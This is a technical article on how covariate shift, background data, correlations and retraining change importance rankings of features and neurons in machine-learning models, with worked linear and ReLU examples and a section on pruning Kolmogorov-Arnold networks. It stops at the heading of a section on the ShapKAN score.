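# Feature and neuron importance rankings under covariate shift

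## What an importance ranking is and how covariate shift can change it

An importance ranking orders the parts of a machine-learning model by how much each one matters to the model's output. The parts can be input features, such as income and debt in a model that scores loan applications, or neurons, the internal units of a neural network. A geneticist might use the top of a ranking to choose which genes to study next, and an engineer might use the bottom to choose which neurons to prune, or remove, to make the network smaller. The ranking is based on importance scores, one per feature or neuron, which most methods compute on a sample of data. A different sample can therefore produce a different ranking, even if the model stays the same.

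Suppose a trained model computes f(x₁, x₂) = x₁² + 3x₂, and let a feature's importance be the average slope of the output with respect to that feature over a sample of inputs. The slope for x₂ is 3 everywhere, but the slope for x₁ is 2x₁, so it depends on where the inputs lie. If the sample's x₁ values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average slope for x₁ is 1 and x₂ ranks first. If they are spread evenly between 2 and 3, the average is 5 and x₁ ranks first. Each ranking is correct only for the sample used to compute it.

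### Covariate shift and concept drift

The move from one sample to the other is a covariate shift, which means that the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes while the relation of the target to the inputs, P(Y|X), stays the same. *Model Transferability with Responsive Decision Subjects* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from lending. A classifier weights debt at −10 and savings at +5, so an applicant with $40,000 of debt and $20,000 of savings does best to use the savings to pay down the debt. As applicants adapt, debts and savings in the incoming data both fall. This is a covariate shift if a person with a given level of debt and savings is still as likely to qualify as before. If a recession made the same person less likely to repay, P(Y|X) would change, which is called concept drift.

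*Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) distinguishes covariate shift from concept drift in this way, but *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) follows a tradition in which "concept drift" covers both, with covariate shift as the "virtual" kind. A paper with "concept drift" in its title may therefore study only changes in the input distribution.

A covariate shift can stay inside the range of the training data or leave it. If the toy model was trained on values of x₁ between 0 and 3, both samples above fall within that range, but a sample with x₁ between 4 and 5 falls outside it. The second case is different because, as Chen and Xia (2026) show in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, data determine P(Y|X) only on their support, roughly the region where inputs occur with positive probability. An average of P(Y|X) over inputs outside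 that region is mathematically arbitrary, so the training data provide no P(Y|X) there that could "stay the same". Their remedy is to pair new inputs with nearby old ones and compare the outcomes within each pair. This gives a definite number, but it compares outcomes at neighbouring inputs, not at the same input.

The model still returns an output at x₁ = 4.5, just as it does at 1.5, so we can compute a ranking there. That ranking describes how the model behaves on inputs unlike those it was trained on, but we cannot tell from the training data whether that behaviour matches anything in the world.

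### How importance scores work

The slope in the toy example is a gradient score. The best-known failure of such scores is saturation, and *How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2018) discusses a case of it. If a network doubles its input and caps the result at 1, the slope at an input of 1 is zero, even though the input alone raised the output from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients, an earlier method that the paper builds on, avoids this by averaging each feature's slope along a straight line from a neutral baseline input, such as a black image, to the actual input. It then multiplies that average by the change in the feature's value.

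Shapley values come from cooperative game theory. The Shapley value of feature i is the average change in the prediction, V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S), when i joins the set S of features already present, taken over all orders in which the features can be added one at a time. SHAP is the most widely used way to apply Shapley values to single predictions. A model cannot run with a feature missing, so SHAP fills the gap with values from background data. For instance, to value an applicant's good payment history, it compares predictions that include that history with predictions that use payment histories from other people's records. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, stress that different background data define different Shapley values, so the choice of background is part of what SHAP measures.

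Permutation importance is computed over a whole labelled dataset. The analyst shuffles one feature's values among the examples, which breaks the feature's link to the labels and the other features, and records how much the model's error rises. *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2024) surveys importance scores and points out that shuffling creates implausible examples. One alternative in the survey draws the replacement values conditionally on the other features. Another, leave-one-covariate-out, retrains the model without the feature, so its score no longer describes only the original model.

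Magnitude-based scores treat the size of a weight or activation as its importance, without measuring its effect on the output. Removal scores, also called ablation scores, measure that effect directly by removing the unit and recording how the output changes. Removal is the obvious standard for judging the other families of scores, but it requires choosing whether to replace the unit's value with zero, an average or a value from some other input.

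### From features to neurons, and from one input to many

Most of these ideas carry over to neurons with small changes. Conductance, the score that Dhamdhere and colleagues propose, is the share of integrated gradients that flows through a given neuron y. With F for the network's output, x for the input and x′ for the baseline, it is

Cond(y) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂y)(∂y/∂xᵢ) dα,

where α runs along the line from x′ to x. Within any one layer the conductances add up to F(x) − F(x′), so they divide the whole prediction among the neurons of that layer.

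Dhamdhere and colleagues tested conductance on 100 photographs and an image-recognition network, using filters as the units. A filter is a group of neurons that apply the same weights at every position of the image. They removed high-scoring filters one at a time and measured the drop in the network's score for its top label. Conductance correlated with that drop at 0.79 and plain activation size at 0.07. Gradient times activation did best, at 0.92, but they warn that the test favours it, since removing one filter at a time is close to measuring a gradient. Activation size can mislead because a neuron can be very active and matter little, or push the output down while its activation stays positive.

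*Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) treats neurons as the players of the game. V(S) is now the performance of the network with only the neurons in S working, while every other neuron's output is fixed at its average over a set of images. In Inception-v3, an image classifier with 17,216 filters before its final layer, removing the ten filters with the highest scores cut accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top twenty cut it to 8%. Removing twenty random filters did not change accuracy. V can be any measure of performance, including the gap in accuracy between groups of people, and a neuron's importance is defined only for a particular V and set of images. The scores also add across datasets, so a neuron's total over two hospitals' patients is the sum of its scores at each.

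A local score measures importance for one input. A global ranking, which covers the model as a whole, usually comes from averaging local scores over a sample. With SHAP, the usual method is to average absolute values, so that a feature's positive and negative effects on different predictions don't cancel out. Neuhof and Benjamini (2024), in *Confident Feature Ranking*, build their statistics on this structure, in which every global score is a mean of simpler base scores. Averaging is also the main way the input distribution affects the ranking, because the average depends on which inputs are sampled. A score computed from the weights alone uses no data, so covariate shift cannot change it, but this stability is not evidence that the score is correct.

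### Measuring whether two rankings agree

Take five features with the following made-up scores on two samples.

| Feature | Score, sample 1 | Rank | Score, sample 2 | Rank | Squared rank difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 1 | 28 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 28 | 2 | 30 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 15 | 3 | 14 | 4 | 1 |
| D | 14 | 4 | 15 | 3 | 1 |
| E | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

Spearman's rho is calculated from the differences in rank, d. For n items without ties it equals 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), here 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Kendall's tau is calculated from pairs of features. Five features make ten pairs, of which eight keep their order and two (A with B, C with D) reverse it, so tau is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) also uses the share of pairs in the same order, which is 0.8 here and, like rho and tau, describes the whole list.

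Top-k overlap compares only the k highest-ranked features in each list. It is usually measured with the Jaccard index, which is the number of features in both top-k sets divided by the number in either. For k = 2, both sets are {A, B} and the overlap is 1, even though the top feature has changed. For k = 3, the sets are {A, B, C} and {A, B, D}, which share two of four features, so the overlap is 0.5. These measures have given 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 for the same pair of lists, so a claim that a ranking "held" means little unless it names the measure.

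The cosine similarity of the two columns of scores is 0.998. Cosine similarity depends on the angle between the two score vectors, which barely changes when two features with nearly equal scores trade places. *Faking feature importance* (2022) counts this as robustness to small changes in score, which is fair if the scores are what matters. If people act on the order, however, cosine similarity hides the change they care about. *Exploiting the Relationship Between Kendall's Rank Correlation and Cosine Similarity* (2022) proves that a higher cosine goes with a higher tau, but only in expectation, so a particular pair of explanations can be an exception. *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* (2023) works through a case in which one explanation has exactly the right order and another has an order that correlates negatively with the truth, yet the second scores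 higher on cosine similarity.

Rank measures can fall even when nothing of interest has changed. If a dataset has many unimportant features, their scores are all close to zero and their order is mostly noise, which lowers rho and tau. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) recommends Spearman's rho but acknowledges this problem.

One response is to use a measure that gives more weight to the top of the list. AWS's *Feature attribution drift for models in production* describes a commercial monitoring service that uses such a measure to compare the feature order on live data with the order on training data. The service puts the training scores in the live order, discounts each by its position, adds them up, and divides by the same sum for the original order. An unchanged ranking gives 1, and the service raises an alert below 0.90. The example in the table gives 0.987.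 A monitor with that threshold would not raise an alert, even though the top feature and the top three changed, because the features that swapped had similar training scores.

### Sampling noise sets a floor

Two samples from the same distribution can also give different rankings. Neuhof and Benjamini trained a model to predict bicycle rentals, kept it fixed, and drew 1,000 samples of 50 observations each. The SHAP ranking placed the working-day feature just above the month in 69.4% of the samples and just below it in 29.1%. Someone comparing one spring sample with one autumn sample could therefore mistake sampling variation for an effect of the season.

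The explainer also adds noise. Computing an exact Shapley value for one of d features requires 2^(d−1) subsets of the other features, so practical versions of SHAP sample the subsets. Hwang and colleagues ran SHAP twice on one rejected loan application, with the same model and a confident prediction. The top three features were credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration in the first run, and savings, checking account and credit history in the second. On a larger credit dataset, the top feature differed between two runs on the same applicant in 42.9% of comparisons for one neural model. On two smaller datasets, it stayed the same about 96% of the time, so the size of the problem depends heavily on the data. Across models and sampling schemes on the larger dataset, the distance between score vectors almost never exceeded a threshold they set from randomised scores, but the difference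 between top-three sets exceeded its own random benchmark in 10% to 65% of comparisons.

Statisticians have developed tests for how much of a ranking to believe. Neuhof and Benjamini compare every pair of features with a paired t-test, correct for the number of tests, and turn the results into an interval of ranks for each feature. With p features, one that is significantly more important than three others and significantly less important than one has a rank between 2 and p − 3. The intervals hold jointly, so they remain valid when a reader picks out the top few features after seeing the list. Goldwasser and Hooker object that correcting for all pairs removes much of the power to detect real differences. Their procedure tests whether the first feature truly ranks above the rest, then tests the second against those below it, and stops at the first failure. It outputs the number of top places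 that the data support.

In *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026) compute a similar number in a different way. They run the explainer many times on one input, estimate the spread of each feature's score, and find the longest run of top-ranked features in which no two spreads overlap by more than a chosen amount. This run got shorter when they packed more features into the same range of importance, since closely spaced scores make a ranking fragile whatever the method.

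These procedures test whether a ranking reflects its own population. Claiming that a shift changed the ranking also requires showing that rankings from the old and new inputs agree clearly less than rankings from repeated, equal-sized samples of the original distribution agree with each other. When data are plentiful, a second check is whether the difference persists as the samples grow, since sampling noise would shrink.

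### Three questions to keep apart

A shift in the inputs can change a fixed model's importance scores without changing its ranking, which depends only on the order of the scores. *Explanation Shift* (Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues, 2023) compares a fixed model's Shapley values on old and new data by training a classifier to tell the two sets apart. In one of its examples, the model is x₁ + x₂ and the features swap ranges, with x₁ going from 0–1 to 1–2 and x₂ going the other way. The predictions keep exactly the same distribution, but the Shapley values change. With the training means as the baseline, the average absolute Shapley value rises from 0.25 to 1 for both features, so they are tied both before and after the shift. A detector of this kind can therefore report a shift when the ranking has not changed.

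The old ranking may no longer be faithful on the new inputs, meaning that it may not match how the output changes when someone removes or alters the ranked units. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) followed a fixed anomaly detector through successive windows of data and found rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.83 between neighbouring windows. It cautions that a preserved order does not guarantee that the top features still drive the model's decisions. A changed order can also be faithful. In the toy model, the importance of x₁ grows with x₁, so a faithful method has to rank the features differently on the two samples.

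Retraining a model can change its ranking for reasons unrelated to the data. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) studies collinear features, which carry much of the same information, such as annual income and the ratio of debt to income. Training with one random seed gives a model that relies more on income, and another seed gives an equally good model that relies more on the ratio. A ranking faithful to each model must reverse the two features, so it can't be stable across both models unless it leaves them tied. No ranking of collinear features can therefore be faithful, stable and complete (without ties) at once. Rankings were unstable in 68% of 77 public datasets. Averaging SHAP scores over 25 or more retrained models brought reversals below 1%, but required reporting ties. Because an old model and its replacement can have different rankings even without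 covariate shift, the baseline for comparing them has to come from models retrained on the original data with other seeds.

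## What the formulas predict

For a linear model, the gradient, SHAP and permutation scores reduce to short formulas that show which changes in the inputs can reorder the features. A fixed model f(x) = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + c has slope bⱼ with respect to feature j at every input, so the gradient score is |bⱼ| on any sample.

SHAP values also depend on the background data. In a linear model, adding feature j to the features already present changes the prediction by bⱼ(xⱼ − mⱼ), where xⱼ is the feature's actual value and mⱼ is its background mean. This change is the same regardless of the order in which features are added, so it equals the SHAP value. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) gives the same formula. Averaging the absolute SHAP values over a sample gives a global score of |bⱼ|·E|xⱼ − mⱼ|.

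For permutation importance, we write the outcome as Y = f(X) + ε, where the error ε has mean zero at every input. Shuffling replaces xⱼ with x′ⱼ, a value from another example, so the error becomes ε + bⱼ(xⱼ − x′ⱼ). When we square this and average, the cross term vanishes because ε has mean zero, so the mean squared error rises by bⱼ²E[(xⱼ − x′ⱼ)²] = 2bⱼ²Var(xⱼ).

### One shifted feature

Let f = 3x₁ + 2x₂ be a model trained on independent features distributed uniformly over [−1, 1]. If x₁ shifts to a uniform distribution over [0.5, 1] and the distribution of x₂ is unchanged, every new input still lies inside the training range. The average distance of x₁ from its training mean rises from 0.5 to 0.75, but its average distance from its current mean falls from 0.5 to 0.125, and its variance falls from 1/3 to 1/48.

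| Score | x₁ and x₂, training inputs | x₁ and x₂, shifted inputs | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3 and 2 | 3 and 2 | Kept |
| Mean absolute SHAP, training background | 1.5 and 1.0 | 2.25 and 1.0 | Kept |
| Mean absolute SHAP, background from the same sample | 1.5 and 1.0 | 0.375 and 1.0 | Reversed |
| Permutation importance | 6 and 2.67 | 0.375 and 2.67 | Reversed |

All of these numbers are correct. With the training background, SHAP explains why the new predictions differ from the average training prediction, and x₁ accounts for most of that difference because all its values are now high. With a background drawn from the new inputs, SHAP explains why the new predictions differ from one another, and x₁ contributes little because it hardly varies among those inputs. A bank needs the training background to explain why this year's applicants score higher than last year's, and the new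 background to explain why this year's applicants score differently from each other.

Permutation importance ranks features in the same order as |bⱼ| times the standard deviation of xⱼ. So x₁ no longer ranks first once its standard deviation falls below two-thirds of that of x₂. For evenly spread values, this happens when the range of x₁ shrinks from 2 to less than 4/3. Moving the whole range of x₁ without narrowing it has no effect. The gradient ranking stays the same under any shift, but it depends on units. If x₁ were recorded in units a tenth as large, its slope would be 0.3 and x₂ would rank first. Multiplying each slope by the feature's standard deviation removes the dependence on units but makes the score depend on the inputs again.

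The permutation formula also requires the model's errors to average zero at every input, and a shift can reveal that a model doesn't meet this condition. Suppose the true relation is Y = 3x₁ − 2x₁² + 2x₂. The best linear fit on the training inputs is 3x₁ + 2x₂ − 2/3, with the same slopes as before. But between 0.5 and 1, the true curve in x₁ rises slightly and then falls back to its starting height, so x₁ has no linear relation to Y there. Shuffling x₁ leaves the average squared error unchanged, so its permutation importance on the new inputs is 0, not 0.375. P(Y|X) is the same for both sets of inputs. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) covers this more general case, in which the score of a linear model also depends on how the features covary with the outcome. For independent features, the score is 2bⱼCov(Y, xⱼ). Gradients and SHAP use no labels, so their values are still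 those in the table.

Much of this carries over to additive models, which sum a separate function gⱼ(xⱼ) for each feature. Gregorutti, Michel and Saint-Pierre (2013), in *Correlation and variable importance in random forests*, prove that the permutation importance of xⱼ in such a model is 2Var(gⱼ(xⱼ)). In the earlier model x₁² + 3x₂, moving x₁ from 0–1 to 2–3 raises its score from 0.18 to 4.18, while the score of x₂, if spread over 0–1, stays at 1.5. A shift in one feature does not change the others' scores, but this no longer holds when features interact. If f = x₁x₂ and the features are independent, the permutation importance of x₁ is 2Var(x₁)E[x₂²], so a shift in x₂ alone can change it.

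### Two hidden units

A ReLU unit passes positive values through and outputs zero for negative ones. The network f = ReLU(x) + 2·ReLU(−x) has one input and two such units, the first active when x is positive and the second when x is negative. When inputs are spread evenly over [−1, 1], the units' mean contributions to the output are 0.25 and 0.5. When inputs are spread evenly over [0, 1] instead, the means become 0.5 and 0.

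A magnitude-based score from the output weights is 1 for the first unit and 2 for the second, whatever the inputs. Its order is therefore stable, but it ranks the second unit higher even on the new inputs, where that unit is inactive.

The ranking by mean contribution reverses well before the second unit stops activating. If a share s of the inputs is positive, with values spread uniformly on each side of zero, the mean contributions are 0.5s for the first unit and 1 − s for the second. The first unit ranks higher once s exceeds two-thirds.

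With removal scores, the order depends on the replacement value. On [0, 1], replacing the first unit with zero changes the output by 0.5 on average, while replacing the second with zero changes nothing. Replacing each unit with its average over the training inputs instead raises the second unit's contribution from 0 to 0.5 on every input but changes the first unit's by only 0.31 on average, so the silent second unit ranks first. Rankings from *Neuron Shapley*, which also uses averages, can therefore depend on which images are used to compute those averages.

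### The choice of background data

Changing the background can reverse a ranking even when the model and the explained input stay the same. *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021) gives an example where a model adds four features and the input is (1, 2, 3, 4). The SHAP values are 1, 2, 3 and 4 against a background of zeros, but very different against 100 points drawn evenly from 0 to 10. For the second background, every mⱼ is close to 5, so the formula bⱼ(xⱼ − mⱼ) gives about −4, −3, −2 and −1, which reverses the ranking by absolute size.

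For linear models, only the background mean matters. For other models, *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) shows that the right procedure is to compute scores against individual background points and average them. Replacing the background with its average point can even change a score's sign. In the two-unit network, the average point of [−1, 1] is 0, where the output is 0, but the average output over that range is 0.75. An input of 0.5 therefore gets a score of 0.5 against the average point and −0.25 against the full background.

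In clinical data the effect is milder. *Balanced background and explanation data are needed in explaining deep learning models* (2022) reports that the SHAP ranking for a patient mortality model varied when the minority outcome's share of the background data rose from 8.8% to 50%. *An empirical study of the effect of background data size* (2022) found that larger backgrounds gave more stable rankings, but the exact order of the variables still differed between background samples. The most and least important variables changed rank less than those in between.

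### How far scores can move before the order changes

Suppose unit A's score exceeds unit B's by g. If both scores move by less than g/2, their order stays the same, because A's loss and B's gain total less than g. A whole ranking stays the same if every score moves by less than half the smallest gap between neighbours. For the set of top k units to stay the same, only the gap between places k and k + 1 matters. Variables in the middle of a list often have similar scores, which may be why their ranks were the least reliable in the clinical study.

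The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the linear example with the training background, the score of x₁ changes by 0.75, which is more than the gap of 0.5, but the order holds because the score increases. An exact test would check whether the change in B minus the change in A is smaller than g.

The movement can sometimes be bounded without computing new scores. If a global score averages a fixed per-input quantity between 0 and M, it can move by at most M times the total variation distance between the old and new inputs. That distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event. In the two-unit network, contributions never exceed 2 and half the gap is 0.125, so the bound guarantees the order until the share of positive inputs reaches 56%. The order actually reverses at 67%. The bound does not cover permutation importance,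 or SHAP with a changing background, because their per-input quantities also change with the distribution.

### Estimating the new ranking from the old data

An analyst may want a ranking for a new population before any labelled data from it exist. Density-ratio weighting can provide one under covariate shift. Let p be the density of the training inputs and q the density of the new ones, and give each training example the weight r(x) = q(x)/p(x). Examples that are common in the new population but rare in the old one get large weights. For any quantity h,

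E_q[h] = ∫ h(x)q(x) dx = ∫ h(x)r(x)p(x) dx = E_p[h·r],

so a weighted average over the training data equals a plain average over the new population. *Double Debiased Covariate Shift Adaptation Robust to Density-Ratio Estimation* (2023) states this identity for squared error, where it holds because P(Y|X) is the same in both populations. The weights themselves need only unlabelled examples from the new population, as *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) points out. *Robust Estimation of Loss-Based Measures of Model Performance under Covariate Shift* (2022) uses such weights to estimate a fixed model's error in a new population, and notes that they can also come from the odds that an example belongs to one population or the other.

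Gradient and SHAP scores need no labels, so anyone who has the new inputs can compute them without weighting. Weighting is more useful for permutation importance, which compares two errors and so needs labels. The error on each intact example gets the weight r(x). The error on each shuffled example gets the product of two weights, one for the original example and one for the example that supplied the replacement xⱼ, because the replacement value should also come from the new population.

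Leaving out the donor's weight can reverse the ranking of two features. In the linear example, r is 4 for training examples with x₁ between 0.5 and 1, and 0 for the rest. Weighting both members of each pair gives x₁ its correct score of 0.375, below x₂'s score of 2.67. If the analyst weights only the recipients, the donated values come from the whole of [−1, 1], and x₁ scores 8.25, which ranks it above x₂.

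Weighting requires the training data to cover every region where new inputs occur, as *Stratified Learning* (2021) states explicitly. In *A Theoretical Analysis on Independence-driven Importance Weighting for Covariate-shift Generalization*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) make the stronger assumption that the two distributions have the same support. Suppose x₁ moves to [0.5, 1.5] instead. Its true mean absolute SHAP score, with the training background, is 3, but the weighted estimate is 1.125 because no training example lies above 1. The weights average 0.5 rather than the expected 1, which is a useful warning. Forcing them to average 1 removes the warning and gives 2.25, the score for a population confined to [0.5, 1]. For SHAP, the analyst can run the model on the new inputs, but permutation importance needs outcomes for inputs above 1, and the training data contain none.

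Partial coverage also makes the weighted average unreliable. *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views* (2017) warns that a few training points, or even one, can dominate the average, and that the standard guarantees require E_p[r²] to be finite, a condition that often fails in practice. Even a finite value can be too large. If the inputs are normally distributed and their mean shifts by m standard deviations, E_p[r²] is e^(m²). Dividing the sample size by this number gives a rough effective sample size. By that measure, 1,000 training examples are equivalent to about 370 after a shift of one standard deviation, 18 after two, and less than one after three. Eighteen examples are unlikely to be enough to rank two features with similar scores reliably.

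One compromise is to raise the weights to a power between 0 and 1. A lower power reduces the variance but corrects less of the shift, as *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) describes. A ranking computed with these weights estimates importance in a population between the old one and the new one. The ratio itself must also be estimated, and *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) notes that much existing work assumes the ratio is either bounded or known exactly.

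### Shuffling is itself a covariate shift

Permutation importance tests the model on shifted inputs even when the incoming data have not changed, because shuffling one of two correlated features creates implausible combinations of values. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of a model with sex and pregnancy as features, where shuffling produces pregnant men.

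They simulated ten features with known slopes, five of them equal to 1, and trained linear models, random forests and small neural networks on 2,000 observations. With independent features, all three models ranked the features in the same order. When x₁ and x₂ had a correlation of 0.9, the linear models kept that order, but the forests and neural networks ranked x₁ and x₂ above the three other features with the same slope, and often above one with a slope of 1.2. The training points lay along a diagonal in the plane of x₁ and x₂, but the shuffled points filled the square, so the flexible models had to extrapolate.

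These inflated scores are misleading about the training data. But if the correlation later disappears, the strange combinations become ordinary inputs, and the scores describe how the model behaves on them.

*Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of the extrapolation by drawing replacement values that fit the other features. This also changes the quantity being estimated. For a linear model with zero-mean errors, the score becomes 2bⱼ² times the variance of xⱼ that the other features leave unexplained. *Feature Importance* (Verdinelli and Wasserman, 2023) shows that leave-one-covariate-out importance is half of this. Both scores therefore change with the correlations between features, even if the model and each feature's own distribution stay the same.

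Verdinelli and Wasserman (2021), in *Decorrelated Variable Importance*, take the opposite approach and estimate how important a feature would be if it were independent of the rest. Their estimator contains the density ratio p(x)p(z)/p(x, z), where x is the feature and z the others. This is density-ratio weighting again, except that the new population is hypothetical, and it has the same weakness. When x and z are highly correlated, large regions contain no data, so the estimate depends on extrapolation. *Targeted Learning for Variable Importance* (2024) finds a similar unstable ratio when estimating permutation importance.

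### When only the correlations shift

One example is the function f = 3x₁ + 2x₂ + 2.5x₃, whose features are each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The features are independent at first, then the correlation between x₁ and x₂ rises to 0.8 and nothing else changes.

| Score | x₁, x₂, x₃ before | x₁, x₂, x₃ after | Order after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary permutation | 18, 8, 12.5 | 18, 8, 12.5 | x₁, x₃, x₂ (unchanged) |
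| Conditional permutation | 18, 8, 12.5 | 6.48, 2.88, 12.5 | x₃, x₁, x₂ |
| Mean absolute SHAP, ordinary | 2.39, 1.60, 1.99 | 2.39, 1.60, 1.99 | x₁, x₃, x₂ (unchanged) |
| Mean absolute SHAP, conditional | 2.39, 1.60, 1.99 | 2.34, 2.08, 1.99 | x₁, x₂, x₃ |

Conditional SHAP fills in a missing feature with values that fit the features present, so each of two correlated features gets credit for the information it carries about the other. Mougan and colleagues use a similar example to show that SHAP values can change even when each feature's own distribution stays the same. The same shift moves x₃ to first place under conditional permutation and to last place under conditional SHAP.

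The ranking also depends on the sign of the correlation. At −0.8, x₁ and x₂ partly cancel, and conditional SHAP puts x₃ first. Similarly, *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis* (2021) found that, in a related score for a sum of three inputs, a negative correlation between two of them raised the share of the third. As a positive correlation approaches 1, the scores of the correlated pair converge, and *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (2017) shows that they are equal when the correlation is perfect. But with two standardised features, conditional SHAP never reverses their order. The difference between the variances of their scores is (b₁² − b₂²)(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation, so it shrinks as the correlation strengthens but doesn't change sign.

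Chen and colleagues argue that whether an importance score should respond to correlations depends on whether the ranking is meant to describe the model or the data. They trained a linear model of mortality without body mass index, and conditional SHAP still gave body mass index some importance because it correlates with features the model does use. On loan data, they set each applicant's features to their means in order of importance. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the ordinary SHAP order than with the conditional one, because ordinary SHAP ranks features by their effect on the model's output. On simulated drug responses built from real gene data, conditional SHAP recovered more of the genes that affected the response than ordinary SHAP did. These results suggest that someone auditing a fixed model should prefer ordinary SHAP, whose ranking for a linear model stays the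 same when only the correlations between features change.

Verdinelli and Wasserman treat the slope as a feature's real importance in a linear model and call the influence of correlation a distortion. If an outcome depends on only one of d perfectly correlated features, with slope β, leave-one-covariate-out gives that feature a score of 0 and their Shapley score gives it β²/d. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) takes a similar view and reports that both kinds of score substantially understate correlated features at a correlation of 0.8. A low score is still a correct measure of something narrower, the accuracy we would lose without the feature.

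Some apparent effects of correlation on ordinary permutation importance are due to concept drift. Gregorutti and colleagues analyze a case in which two features each have a fixed correlation with the outcome while their correlation c with each other varies. If the fixed correlation is 0.6, both slopes equal 0.6/(1 + c), and the importance of each feature falls from 0.72 when c is 0 to 0.32 when c is 0.5. If a third, independent feature has a correlation of 0.5 with the outcome, its importance stays at 0.5, so it moves from last to first in the ranking. The ranking changes because the slopes, and therefore P(Y|X), change with c. Under covariate shift, the slopes would stay the same and the correlations with the outcome would change instead.

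### What the collinearity impossibility result implies

The impossibility result described earlier concerns different models trained for the same task. Caraker and colleagues prove it by assuming only the Rashomon property, which means that for any two features in a collinear group, some model scores the first higher and another scores the second higher. Any fixed order of the two features then contradicts at least one model.

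Correlation between features affects how many acceptable models rank them differently, although it does not appear in the proof. The linear case shows how large the effect is. If the true slopes of two standardised features differ by Δ and their correlation is ρ, a model that makes the slopes equal can do so by adding Δ²(1 − ρ)/2 to its expected squared error. For slopes of 3 and 2, the increase is 0.5 when the features are independent and 0.01 when their correlation is 0.98. Suppose the truth is 3x₁ + 2x₂ and a model learns 2x₁ + 3x₂, which reverses the order. At a correlation of 0.98, its extra error is only 0.04, which is easy to miss in noisy data.

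If the correlation falls to zero and neither model is retrained, their permutation scores stay at 18 to 8 and 8 to 18, so neither ranking changes. This is consistent with the theorem, which defines "stable" as the same across models, because here each model is compared only with itself. But the rival's extra error rises from 0.04 to 2. Its ranking is still faithful to the rival model, but labelled data from the new distribution would now show that the model does not match the true relationship between the features and the outcome.

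If the correlation between two features rises instead, retraining may reverse their ranking even though P(Y|X) is unchanged. Caraker and colleagues give a lower bound of 2σ²/(n(1 − ρ)) on the variance of the difference between two estimated slopes, where σ² is the noise variance, n the number of examples and ρ the correlation. With 1,000 examples, a noise variance of 1 and true slopes that differ by 0.2, an ordinary least-squares fit, which attains the bound, will almost never reverse the order of two independent features. At a correlation of 0.9 it reverses them about 8% of the time, and at 0.99 about 33%.

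When the true slopes are equal, the linear version of the theorem holds at any correlation, including zero, because even the smallest fitting error determines which feature ranks higher. Collinearity extends the problem to features that truly differ in importance.

Switching to conditional SHAP does not help if the two features have equal causal effects and symmetric positions in the causal structure. The result is less clear when their effects differ. At a correlation of 0.9 and a difference of 0.2, retrained models disagree about the order in 48% of comparisons in one of the paper's simulations and in none in another. The threshold at which a real difference becomes visible is therefore still uncertain.

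The paper also predicts how unevenly gradient-boosted trees, which add many small decision trees in sequence, will split on two equivalent features. The feature chosen first should get 1/(1 − ρ²) times as many splits as the other, or 5.26 times as many at a correlation of ρ = 0.9. The measured ratios at that correlation were between 1.30 and 2.49, depending on tree depth. For trees of depth 3, the ratio rose only from 1.19 at a correlation of 0.3 to 1.30 at 0.9.

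## Small networks scored on part of their input range

*Shift-Invariant Attribute Scoring for Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks via Shapley Value* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a neuron score called ShapKAN. The researchers promise "consistent importance rankings regardless of input parameterization". They tested the score on networks with only five hidden neurons and published every neuron's average score, so anyone can recompute the rankings.

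### Kolmogorov-Arnold networks and their usual score

In an ordinary neural network, each connection multiplies its input by a number, and each neuron applies a fixed function, such as ReLU, to the sum of its inputs. A Kolmogorov-Arnold network, or KAN, instead learns a nonlinear function for each connection, or edge, and each neuron only adds its inputs. *KAN* (Liu, Wang et al., 2024) extended this design to any width and depth. The name comes from a theorem that one-variable functions and addition are enough to express any continuous function of several variables on a bounded domain.

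Each curve is the sum of a spline, which consists of short polynomial pieces joined smoothly, and a fixed smooth function called SiLU, multiplied by an adjustable weight. A network of shape [2, 5, 1] has two inputs, five hidden neurons and one output, so ten curves lead into the hidden neurons and five lead out. A scientist can plot all fifteen curves and replace any that look like a sine or a parabola with the matching formula. Pruning is an important step in using a KAN because fewer neurons give a shorter formula, but pruning the wrong neurons can lose the formula altogether.

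The standard pruning rule measures each curve φ by its L1 norm, the average size of its output over N sample inputs:

|φ|₁ = (1/N) Σₛ |φ(x⁽ˢ⁾)|.

A neuron's incoming score is the largest L1 norm among the curves that enter it, and its outgoing score is the largest among those that leave it. *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026) gives the usual rule, which keeps a neuron only if both scores exceed 0.01. These magnitude-based scores depend on the sample. Fan and colleagues point out that pykan, the KAN developers' software, overwrites its stored activations each time the model runs, so the scores come from whichever inputs the model processed last.

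### The ShapKAN score

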